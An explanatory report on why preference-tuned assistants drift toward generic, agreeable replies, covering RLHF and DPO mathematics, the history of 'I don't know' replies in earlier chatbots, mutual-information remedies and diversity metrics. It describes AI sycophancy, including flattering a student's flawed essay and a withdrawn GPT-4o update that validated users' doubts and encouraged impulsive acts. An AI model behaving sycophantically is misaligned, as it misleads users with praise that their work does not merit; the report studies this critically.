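# Why preference-tuned assistants drift toward generic agreeable commentary

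## How assistants are trained, and what generic agreement looks like

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. A company then trains the model further to answer requests. Much of this training relies on preference judgements, in which a person or another model reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Users and researchers often complain that these assistants make comments that would fit almost any input and side with whoever is asking. Many of them blame the preference judgements.

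Suppose a student gives an assistant a short essay arguing that schools should start later in the morning. In her second paragraph, she mentions that her school cut class sizes last autumn. In her third, she writes that grades have risen since the school moved its first lesson to nine o'clock, also last autumn, and that this proves later starts help pupils learn. The rise doesn't prove her claim, because smaller classes could explain it equally well.

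An assistant asked for feedback on an essay about a later school start might reply, "This is a thoughtful, well-argued essay with a clear structure. To make it even stronger, consider adding more evidence and sharpening your conclusion." It might instead reply, "In your third paragraph you credit the later start with the rise in grades, but in your second you mention that class sizes fell in the same term. Do you have figures from a school that changed only one of the two?" The first reply would fit any essay, while the second makes sense only for this one. In this report, "the essay example" refers to these two replies.

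### Four properties that come apart

The praise-and-advice reply has three distinct faults and may have a fourth.

A generic response would fit many different prompts about equally well, so it carries little information about the one it answers. Specificity is the degree to which a response depends on the details of its own prompt. Chatbot researchers have long asked raters to make a rough judgment of specificity. The rater instructions in *Reflect, Not Reflex* (2022) give the example of someone who says they love tennis. "That's nice" counts as not specific, because it would work in dozens of other contexts, while a reply about Roger Federer counts as specific. A generic reply can still make sense. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced Google's chatbot Meena, reports separate ratings for sense and specificity. Some replies from a baseline named GenericBot were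 rated as sensible but not specific, like the "I don't know" of earlier dialogue systems.

A generic reply doesn't have to agree with the writer. "I'm not convinced; the argument needs better support" withholds agreement, but it would fit any essay. "What is the strongest objection to your main claim, and where do you answer it?" is also generic, even though it doesn't flatter the writer and asks about something that may be missing. The same model could produce twenty different questions like this on repeated tries, and they would all still be stock questions.

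The possible fourth fault, low output diversity, would show only across those repeated tries, because output diversity is how much several responses sampled for the same prompt differ from one another. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked a preference-tuned model for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The stories were well formed, but the same name, gender and family relationship kept recurring, and both samples printed in the paper have a Dr. Amelia caring for her father. The extreme case is mode collapse, in which a model concentrates its probability on one or a few of many acceptable responses. Low diversity is plainly a loss in fiction, but it might not be in the essay example, where the student would have no complaint if the assistant pointed to the class sizes on all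 twenty tries.

Varied comments aren't necessarily specific either. *Interaction Theater* (2026) examined AI agents commenting on posts on the social network Moltbook. Most of the agents produced highly varied output, which was enough to make them look engaged. The researchers measured specificity separately, by comparing each comment with its own post and with other posts. To validate their automated metrics, they had a language model rate how specifically 2,000 comments addressed their posts, using categories that included "generic affirmation".

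Sycophancy means endorsing or praising a user's beliefs or work more than accuracy or merit supports, so deserved agreement is not sycophantic. Calling an essay "well-argued" when its main inference fails is. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use a narrower definition, agreement with a false belief that the prompt conveys, though they note that other researchers also count emotional validation, avoidance of pushback and excessive praise. A sycophantic reply can be specific, and it can vary from one try to the next. For example, a reply could quote the student's sentence about grades, knowledgeably relate it to research on adolescent sleep, and congratulate her on proving her point when she hasn't. On another try, the model might flatter a different sentence.

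Engagement here means observably using the user's material by taking up its points, finding its faults or asking about what is missing. It does not mean time spent in an app, as it usually does in the technology business. An assistant could answer the student with a competent page on school timetables and sleep that uses nothing she wrote. That page could still be neutral on whether she is right, different each time she asks, and useless as a response to an essay on any other subject.

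These categories overlap. Most generic replies are also disengaged, and a reply can be specific in its words but generic in its plan. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) gives an example of the latter. Models answering people in distress tended to open by paraphrasing the person's message and validating the feelings in it. One short template of such moves matched 88.0% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, 92.1% from a Llama 3.1 model and 91.1% from Qwen2.5, compared with 61.0% of replies from humans. Each paraphrase is specific to the message it answers, but the moves hardly change. The researchers built their templates on that same sample and warn that they may fit it too closely. On replies from newer models, the match ranged from 61.9% for Qwen3 to 87.9% for Llama 3.3.

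### From text prediction to imitation

Training starts with a base model, a language model that has only learned to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a base model with an assistant. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, answered in two sentences and stopped. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call the underlying problem an objective mismatch, because learning the statistics of text is a different aim from serving a user. Developers cannot train directly on the user's aim because for many requests, such as their example of a request for something funny, nobody knows how to write it down.

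All training after the base model is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Imitation avoids the mismatch without resolving it, because a model can copy good summaries even though nobody has defined what makes a summary good.

Assistants may already become more generic during instruction tuning. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people talked with chatbots that ran on OpenAI's Davinci, a base model, and on TextDavinci, a version tuned to follow instructions. TextDavinci scored highest on most measures, including fluency, sensibleness and humanness, but not on specificity. Its sampled replies included "That sounds like fun!" and "That sounds like a lot of fun!" The researchers suspected that general instruction tuning improves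 most qualities but makes a model more generic, though they noted that tuning on dialogue had improved specificity too in earlier work. Instruction tuning need not involve preference judgements, so those judgements are not the only possible cause of generic replies.

### From comparisons to a reward

Preference tuning comes next. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the SFT model produces two responses to a prompt and a labeler marks the better one. Developers then need to turn thousands of such choices into a score, and for this they generally use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the probability of a labeler preferring y₁ to y₂ depends on the difference between the two rewards:

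P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by about 1.4 has an 80% chance of being preferred, and a difference of about 2.2 raises that to 90%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

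The reward model is a language model, often a copy of the SFT model, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers adjust it until the formula gives high probability to the choices labelers made. It can then score responses that no labeler has seen.

Labelers compare two responses to one prompt at a time, which makes some of the four properties easier to detect than others. A careful labeler who reads the student's essay can tell from a single reply that it is sycophantic or that it ignores what she wrote. Genericness is harder to judge because it depends on how well the reply would fit other prompts, and the labeler can only guess at that. The labeler has no way to see how similar the next twenty replies would be to this one.

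In the reinforcement learning stage the assistant produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. With nothing to restrain it, this process would exploit whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model, and train the assistant π to maximise

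E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the assistant's responses. The second term is weighted by β and contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the assistant's probabilities differ from those of the reference model. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1.

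Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is meant to keep the assistant among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to preserve variety by preventing mode collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the same penalty. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because with no penalty the best strategy would be to give the top-scoring response every time, and with a weak penalty it can come close to that.

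### The optimum, and a second route to it

How close is a matter of calculation, because the objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula follows from the objective, which is the average of r − β·log(π/π_ref) over the assistant's own responses. Dividing by −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns maximising this objective into minimising the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side of the formula, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal π equals the right-hand side of the formula.

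The factor π_ref(y|x) is the response's probability before preference tuning. If it is zero, it stays zero whatever the reward. The factor exp(r(x,y)/β) raises or lowers that probability according to the reward, and because β is small, modest differences in reward become large differences in probability. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. It is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't change their order.

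If the reference model in the essay example writes the praise-and-advice reply and the critical reply equally often, and four in five labelers prefer the praise, the odds of four to one correspond to a reward gap of about 1.4. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises those odds to the tenth power, or about a million to one. Slocum and colleagues work out the same case and find that a response preferred by 80% of people ends up with 99.9999% of the output. If four in five labelers had preferred the criticism, it would have dominated to the same degree. Because the formula itself favors neither reply, Shapira and colleagues locate the source of any bias in the learned reward. Optimisation can amplify that bias but does not create it. Real training only approximates the optimum, so the million-to-one figure shows the direction of the training pressure and may not match the behavior of any given assistant.

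Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. They solved the formula above for the reward, which gives r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z, and substituted the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and the probability of a preference depends only on the assistant and the reference model. Developers can then train the assistant directly on the pairs, raising the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, relative to the same difference in the reference model.

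Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods have the same optimum only under a certain condition. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more, in log-probability, than the reward difference divided by β, DPO training can lower its loss while the assistant still gives the rejected response the higher probability. They grant that RLHF's optimum also ranks the rejected response higher in such cases, as a correct trade-off between reward and penalty. Their result mainly shows that the starting model matters under both methods, and is little help in judging which is more likely to produce generic text.

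Actual training recipes are now more complex than this outline. Lambert describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, as the canonical three-stage case, with roughly 10,000 example answers. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million example answers and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Developers have since greatly expanded that last kind of training, and several now train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one. The "human" in RLHF is also used loosely now. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and its relatives use a strong language model, called an AI judge, instead of a person to choose the preferred answer.

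### The argument to be tested

The case against preference tuning is a chain of four claims:

1. Reward signals favour familiar, vague or agreeing text. Labelers, reward models or AI judges mark it higher than it deserves. One such leaning has a name, typicality bias: a preference for familiar, predictable text when correctness is equal.
2. Optimisation enlarges that tilt, through the factor exp(r(x,y)/β).
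3. The assistant's output becomes generic as a result.
4. Evaluators do not notice, so nobody corrects it.

Lambert lists stock phrases, uninformative and hedging answers, and sycophancy among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models. Over-optimisation means that training kept raising the reward model's score after real quality had stopped improving. He leaves open the research question of which training errors produce which symptoms.

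The step from an enlarged tilt to generic output seems the least secure, because "familiar, vague or agreeing" covers three different preferences. A preference for familiar text could produce stories that all feature Dr. Amelia but still fit their prompts. A preference for agreement could produce erudite flattery of the student's worst sentence. Only a preference for vagueness leads directly to the praise-and-advice reply.

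On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes combined to cause the fault. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. OpenAI later described the model as flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging anger and impulsive acts, but did not mention replies that would fit any prompt.

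## Generic replies in earlier dialogue systems

Chatbots gave replies that would fit any prompt long before developers trained them on preference judgements. ELIZA, a program from 1966, searched the user's message for a keyword and used a hand-written rule to turn the message into a reply. When it found no keyword, it fell back on a generic reply or copied a sentence from earlier in the conversation, according to *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation. By about 2015 researchers were building chatbots that learned to reply from data and had no hand-written fallback, but these still answered "I don't know" to almost anything.

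Earlier dialogue systems were sequence-to-sequence models, a design borrowed from machine translation. One neural network, the encoder, converted the message into numbers, and a second, the decoder, used those numbers to produce a reply one word at a time. Researchers trained the models on millions of exchanges from Twitter or lines from films, treating each reply as a translation of the message before it.

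In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a conversation model on film subtitles and asked it "How old are you?" Its most probable answer was "I don't know", followed by "I'm fine"; "Twenty-five" ranked much lower. Only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know", yet four stock replies made up 32% of the model's output: "Oh my god", "I don't think that is a good idea", "I don't know" and "I don't know what you are talking about".

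### Why the safe reply won

Researchers trained earlier dialogue models to maximise likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the human replies in its training data. This suits translation, where a sentence has few correct versions, but a message in a conversation can have many suitable replies. *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with the message "I would add Metropolis to the list." Its French translations are nearly identical, but the replies to it include praise for the film, a remark about its director and a question about whether it came from a book. A model has to divide its probability among all of these. But "I don't know" can follow a great many messages, so the model gives it some probability after nearly all of them.

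Suppose people answer "What are you doing?" with "I don't know" 2% of the time, and with each of 196 specific answers 0.5% of the time. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would rate "I don't know" four times as probable as any other reply. If a chatbot sampled its replies according to these probabilities, it would give a specific answer 98% of the time. But chatbots of the period usually searched for the most probable reply, and a perfect search would always return "I don't know".

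The usual method was beam search, which builds many candidate replies in parallel, one word at a time, and keeps only the most probable candidates at each step. Li and colleagues kept 200. They also tried a cruder method that takes the most probable next word each time, and so often misses the most probable reply overall. This method produced more varied replies that were also slightly closer to what people had written, which suggests that the most probable reply is not a good one.

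In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) tried to make a translation system produce short, generic output like a dialogue system's. They took English–German training pairs and shuffled varying proportions of them, so that an English sentence was matched with a German sentence from elsewhere in the data. The translations were 98.9% as long as the human ones with no shuffling, 92.6% with three quarters of the pairs shuffled, and 74.0% with all of them shuffled. The system's words also became more common and less varied. A dialogue model of the same design wrote replies 81.3% as long as the human ones.

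The researchers conclude that having many plausible replies could be one cause of short, empty ones. But their experiment also breaks the match between input and output. Several different answers to "What are you doing?" all fit the question, while a shuffled German sentence doesn't fit its English partner at all. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the broader claim that output becomes blander as the input becomes less useful for predicting it.

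Wu and colleagues derive a similar conclusion mathematically. They split replying into choosing a set of words and putting them in order. If a message has K different replies in the data, the probability the model can give to the words of any one reply falls roughly as 1/K, and the safest choice is words that many replies share. The order of the words then depends mostly on grammar and very little on the message. The derivation relies on strong simplifying assumptions, including that the number of messages a universal reply can answer grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. It offers an explanation for the tendency but can't be used to predict how often a given chatbot will say "I don't know".

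### Maximum mutual information

Li and colleagues blamed the objective. Likelihood measures how probable a reply is after a message, but not how much the message had to do with it. They proposed an objective already used in speech recognition, maximum mutual information (MMI). If S is the message (the source) and T is the reply (the target), the mutual information between the two is

log [p(S,T) / (p(S) p(T))] = log p(T|S) − log p(T)

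The first term on the right is the log-probability of the reply after this message, and the second is its log-probability in general. The researchers added a weight λ to control how heavily to penalise replies that are common everywhere, so the chatbot looks for the reply with the highest value of

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

In the example above, "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 after the message. Suppose that its probability in general is also 0.02, while a specific reply has a probability of 0.005 after this message and 0.0001 in general. The generic reply has the higher likelihood. With λ = 0.5 and natural logarithms, however, its new score is −3.91 + 1.96, or about −2.0, while the specific reply scores higher, at −5.30 + 4.61, or about −0.7. This is because the message makes the specific reply 50 times as probable as it usually is, but doesn't change the probability of "I don't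 know". The generic reply would still score higher if λ were below about 0.26.

Li and colleagues trained their models on likelihood, as before, and used this objective only to choose a reply. They used two versions of it.

One version, MMI-antiLM, subtracts the language model's log-probability as the chatbot writes. At first, this could produce broken English, because a language model gives high probability to grammatical sentences as well as common ones. The researchers therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the reply. The grammatical errors tended to come later.

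The other version, MMI-bidi, uses Bayes' theorem to rewrite the score as

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

after dropping a term that is the same for every reply. The new quantity, p(S|T), is the probability of the message given the reply. "Twenty-five" suggests that somebody asked about an age or a number, while "I don't know" suggests almost nothing. To estimate p(S|T), Li and colleagues trained a second model on the same pairs with messages and replies swapped. This reverse model can score only a finished reply, so they generated a long list of candidates with the ordinary model and then reranked it. Reranking can't rescue a list with nothing good on it. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) notes that such lists tend to be bland already, so the method often reduces the problem without removing it.

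### What the new score achieved

Li and colleagues trained models on 23 million Twitter exchanges and on 60 to 70 million lines of film subtitles. They tested the subtitle models on film scripts, which identify the speakers. The table gives two automatic measures. BLEU counts how many word sequences a reply shares with human replies to the same message. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences in all the output, divided by the total number of words.

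| Method | Twitter, BLEU | Twitter, distinct-2 | Films, BLEU | Films, distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.014 |
| Language-model penalty (MMI-antiLM) | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| Reranking with reverse model (MMI-bidi) | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.030 |

Both versions beat likelihood on every measure. Reranking beat the penalty on Twitter but did worse on films, where the researchers found the candidate lists were too dull for reranking to help much. The Twitter comparison somewhat favours the new score because the test conversations were selected partly for being interesting, which puts dull replies at a disadvantage.

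The researchers also showed judges pairs of replies to 1,000 Twitter messages. Reranking beat the standard model by an average of 0.11, where 0 would mean no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.14. However, the researchers had told judges to prefer the more specific reply. The result is good evidence that reranking made replies more specific, but not that people would prefer those replies without that instruction. In a separate exercise without it, judges gave the reranked replies 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality, but they did not rate the standard model's replies for comparison.

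The sample replies are mixed. The standard model's reply to "How much time do you have here?" was "I don't know", while the model with the language-model penalty produced "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." But the penalised model's reply to "I'm losing my grip" was "I'm the only one in the world", which is less common than "I don't know" but hardly a better response.

### Variety or fit?

Li and colleagues called their objective "diversity-promoting", but the diversity they measured differs from output diversity as defined earlier. Distinct-2 compares replies to many different messages, whereas output diversity compares repeated replies to one message. Distinct-2 falls when a chatbot gives every message the same stock answer, so it partly measures genericness. A chatbot that always searches for the best reply has no output diversity, however specific that reply is.

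Even when replies vary from one message to the next, they aren't necessarily good. An older translation-style chatbot in the same Twitter comparison had a distinct-2 of 0.351, above the 0.270 for reranking, yet judges preferred the reranked replies by 0.29. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, argue that reranking really addressed relevance, since it scores how well the reply predicts the message.

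Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, treat informativeness and variety as separate problems. A chatbot that alternates between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" is varied but uninformative. To make replies more informative, their method builds mutual information into training by rewarding replies from which a reverse model can predict the original message. For variety, it trains a second network to tell generated replies from human ones, and trains the chatbot to make that harder.

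The gains were modest. In comparisons on 600 messages, judges found replies from the fuller version of the method more informative than those from MMI reranking 51.6% of the time, and about equally relevant. They found human replies more informative than the fuller version's 61.5% of the time. On this Reddit data, MMI reranking had a lower distinct-2 than the standard model, 0.127 against 0.153, so the large increase that Li and colleagues reported did not occur in every setting.

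### Later diagnoses

Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, reviewed existing explanations for dull replies. Some researchers thought the models lacked a source of variation, some blamed the objective, and others thought the message had too little influence on the decoder. Jiang and de Rijke added over-confidence as another possible cause. They plotted a model's word-by-word probabilities as it answered a message and found that its top probability kept rising through the reply. They attribute this to the decoder relying more and more on its own previous words and less on the message, so that one bland choice early on leads to others. They suggested penalising confident predictions during training, but did not test it. *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss* (2019) traces the over-confidence to training that favours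 frequent words.

Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, changed the data instead. For each reply in DailyDialog, a set of everyday English conversations, they computed the entropy of the messages that came before it:

H(t) = −Σ p(s|t) log₂ p(s|t)

A reply has an entropy of 0 if it only ever follows one message, and 3 if it follows eight different messages equally often. Filtering out message-reply pairs whose reply had an entropy above 1 removed about 7% of the data, and a model trained on the rest beat one trained on all the data in 16 of 17 automatic measures.

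No people rated the replies, and the researchers' own checks cast doubt on the measures. On Twitter data, some measures scored randomly chosen replies higher than the model's.

Khayrallah and Sedoc returned to the same dataset with a more direct test. They started from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, the rules he thought people follow when they cooperate in conversation. The maxim of quantity is to be as informative as the exchange requires. If someone asks what color grass is, "Grass is purple" breaks the maxim of quality, which requires truth, and "I like pizza" breaks the maxim of relation, which requires relevance. "I don't know" breaks the maxim of quantity if the speaker could have given a better answer. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023) also treats genericness as a failure of quantity. It suggests comparing a reply's probability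 with and without its context, which is the MMI comparison with λ = 1.

For each message in the training data, Khayrallah and Sedoc compared the model's score for "I don't know" with its score for the actual human reply, adjusting for length. "I don't know" scored higher 71.5% of the time, even though the model had seen the human reply in training. Filtering by entropy reduced this to 62.1%. Tuning the training settings, such as vocabulary size and the measures against overfitting, reduced it to 4.7% without any filtering.

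This result makes it hard to attribute generic replies entirely to messages with many valid replies. According to Csaky and colleagues, about 60,000 of the 72,000 different messages in DailyDialog have only one reply in the data. For those messages, a model that had learned its training data well should have ranked the human reply first. Poor training settings evidently contributed. Label smoothing, one of the remedies Jiang and de Rijke had suggested, helped in the tuning, but the untuned model had also used it.

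Tuning stopped the model from favouring "I don't know" but made its replies only slightly more interesting. Judges rated the untuned model's replies 2.6 out of 5 for interestingness and the tuned model's 2.7, against 4.0 for human replies. Filtering and tuning together raised the rating to 3.3, but coherence fell from 3.5 to 3.1.

### How far the comparison with today's assistants holds

The praise-and-advice reply in the essay example, like "I don't know", would fit almost any input. Though much longer, it still fails on quantity because it tells the student almost nothing about her essay. It also fails on quality because it calls a faulty argument "well-argued". The chatbots of 2015 had no particular tendency to praise or agree with the user. One of their four most common replies was "I don't think that is a good idea", which came from the way people talk in films. The old explanation might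 account for generic replies, but it doesn't explain why an assistant would side with the user.

The old remedy wouldn't fix sycophancy either. Flattery that quotes the student's sentence about grades would score high on p(S|T), because the quotation makes her essay easier to predict. The formulaic empathic replies described earlier would also score high, because they paraphrase the message they answer.

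The causes also differ. In 2015, systems produced generic replies because those replies were common, whether or not anyone liked them. Under preference tuning, a common reply starts with a higher probability, but the reward can outweigh that advantage. Suppose the reference model assigns the earlier probabilities of 0.02 to the generic reply and 0.005 to the specific one. If the reward model scores the generic reply 0.3 higher and β is 0.1, the optimum raises the generic reply's advantage from 4 to 1 to about 80 to 1. If the reward model instead scores the specific reply 0.3 higher, the specific reply becomes about five times as probable as the generic one. Like the old search, tuning with a small β concentrates the output on whatever scores highest, but what scores highest now depends mainly on the reward.

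Reinforcement learning was an early method for reducing generic replies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) rewarded a chatbot for mutual information with the preceding turns, for adding something new, and for turns unlikely to be answered with any of eight listed dull replies. Judges who compared whole simulated conversations preferred this chatbot 72% of the time and the MMI model 12% of the time. For single replies, the margin was only 40% to 36%. The chatbot had also learned to end with questions. It answered "I don't want to go home tonight" with "Why?", which keeps a conversation going but would fit many other messages. The researchers said that a hand-written reward could not capture everything that makes a conversation good, and that the system would ideally receive "real rewards from humans".

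Human rewards bring back a version of the original problem if they depend too little on the prompt. Suppose that a reward model's score has two parts:

r(x,y) = g(y) + h(x,y)

Here g(y) depends only on the response and h(x,y) on how well it fits the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula then includes the difference g(y₁) − g(y₂), so labelers' general liking for a polite tone or a tidy structure can enter the reward. If h were zero, the reward model would rank responses in the same order for every prompt. The KL penalty would still hold the assistant to responses that are fairly probable under the reference model for the given prompt. Courteous praise would meet that condition for almost every prompt, but a detailed reply about Roger Federer would meet it for few. A score that ignores the input therefore favours replies that fit every input, whether the score is a probability or a reward.

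Experiments can measure how far real reward models ignore the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) examined reward models that score solutions to reasoning problems. Deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting steps of the solution. This suggests that the models partly ignore the prompt, but a worked solution often reveals the question, so a reward model could judge it reasonably well without seeing the question. Feedback on an essay is different, because nobody can check a comment such as "well-argued" without reading the essay. *Poolwise* (2026) sets out a more direct test, which scores the same response paired in turn with its own prompt, a fixed generic instruction, and other prompts, some similar and some unrelated. If a reward model takes fit to the prompt into account, its score should fall sharply when the prompt is wrong.

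The old cause may also still apply. Supervised fine-tuning still maximises the likelihood of example answers, and a request for feedback has many valid answers, some of which share stock phrases. Assistants now usually sample their replies instead of searching for the most probable one, which weakens the effect, but sampling settings that favour probable words bring some of it back. An assistant could therefore become generic before preference tuning begins, and there is some sign of this in the results for TextDavinci. To show that preference tuning is responsible, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after that stage.

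## Measuring variety, and measuring fit to the prompt

To compare a model before and after preference tuning, researchers need to quantify what changed. Most available measures compare a model's responses with one another, so they measure variety. Genericness depends on how a response relates to its prompt, so it requires other measures.

Researchers measure output diversity, or variety within a prompt, by scoring several responses to the same prompt together and averaging the scores over many prompts. They measure variety across prompts, as Li and colleagues did, by pooling one response to each of many prompts. An assistant that has a different comment for every essay, but repeats it word for word whenever the student asks again, has no variety within a prompt and plenty across prompts. An assistant that picks at random from the same twenty stock comments for every essay has as much variety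 within a prompt as across prompts.

### Counting word sequences

Distinct-n extends the distinct-2 measure to word sequences of any length n. The usual version divides the number of different sequences by the total number of sequences rather than the total number of words. If an assistant gives the same 20-word comment sixteen times, and no word recurs within the comment, distinct-1 is 20/320, or about 0.06. A set of comments in which no word recurs scores 1.

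Longer texts reuse common words, so distinct-n falls with length even when the responses are no more alike. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) partly corrects for this. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give the formula as

EAD = U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

Here U is the number of different sequences, T is the total number, and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. The denominator is the average number of different items in T random draws from V equally likely items. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a thousand draws yield about 990 different items, but a hundred thousand yield only about 43,000. Dividing by this number instead of T reduces the penalty on long texts but doesn't remove it, because real words are far from equally likely.

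Self-BLEU applies BLEU, the overlap score from machine translation, to pairs of responses from the same model. A high Self-BLEU indicates low variety because the responses share much of their wording.

All three measures depend on wording, so they can score responses as varied even when they mean the same thing. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives the example of someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The replies "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful" share almost no words but give the same answer. Tevet and Berant call this diversity of form without diversity of content.

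### Comparing meanings

To measure variety in content more directly, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Mean embedding distance is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of responses to a prompt. A value near 0 means that the responses all say roughly the same thing, at least as measured by that network.

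Two texts that disagree can still have similar embeddings because they share a subject. Another measure therefore uses a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of responses, researchers subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication in each direction, then average the two results. The diversity score is 1 minus the average over all pairs. It is near 0 if the responses imply one another, near 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if they contradict one another on balance. "These figures prove your point" and "These figures do not prove your point" should score close to 2.

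The two measures can give very different results. On questions about contested topics, Karouzos and colleagues found that one model's answers had a mean embedding distance of only 0.09 but contradicted one another on balance. The researchers could not tell whether the model was expressing a range of views or being incoherent. Because inference models are trained on single sentences, they paired the sentences of longer responses in order, so two replies that make the same points in a different order could look unrelated.

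The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number of different responses. Researchers put the cosines between K responses into a K-by-K table, divide every entry by K, and find the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_K, which add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For two responses with a similarity of 0.6, the table has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.3 elsewhere, and its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy is −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2, or about 0.50 with natural logarithms. The score is exp(0.50), or about 1.65, which means the two responses count as about 1.65 different ones. Identical responses have eigenvalues of 1 and 0 and a score of 1, while responses with a similarity of 0 have two eigenvalues of 0.5 and a score of 2.

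The Vendi score can distinguish sets of responses that have the same mean distance. If four responses form two pairs of identical responses, with no similarity between the pairs, their mean distance is 0.67 and their Vendi score is 2. If each of the four instead has a similarity of one third to every other, the mean distance is still 0.67, but the Vendi score is about 3.46. Karouzos and colleagues caution that agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation, because both rely on the same embeddings.

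### Counting useful differences

These measures register some differences that a user might not care about. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot that differ only in character names, such as Dr. Amelia's, count as one.

The NoveltyBench team labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by this standard and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier compares each new response with a randomly chosen member of each existing group. The response joins the first group it matches or, if it matches none, starts a new group. The number of groups among k responses is called distinct_k, which is unrelated to distinct-n despite the similar name.

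A companion score adds quality:

utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) · Σ p^(i−1) · newᵢ · uᵢ

The sum runs over the k responses. The quality rating uᵢ goes from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if response i starts a new group and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes that after each response the user asks for another with probability p, which the researchers set at 0.8. If ten responses are all rated 8 and all differ, the utility is 8. If they are all equivalent, only the first counts and the utility drops to about 1.8.

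That drop makes sense for jokes or holiday ideas, but it would be misleading in the essay example, where ten replies about the class sizes would score 1.8 even though the student needs only one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address how much variety users want, and that a consistent answer may be better for some prompts. Another difficulty is that the quality ratings come from a reward model. If reward models overrate generic text, as critics of preference tuning argue, the utility score will too.

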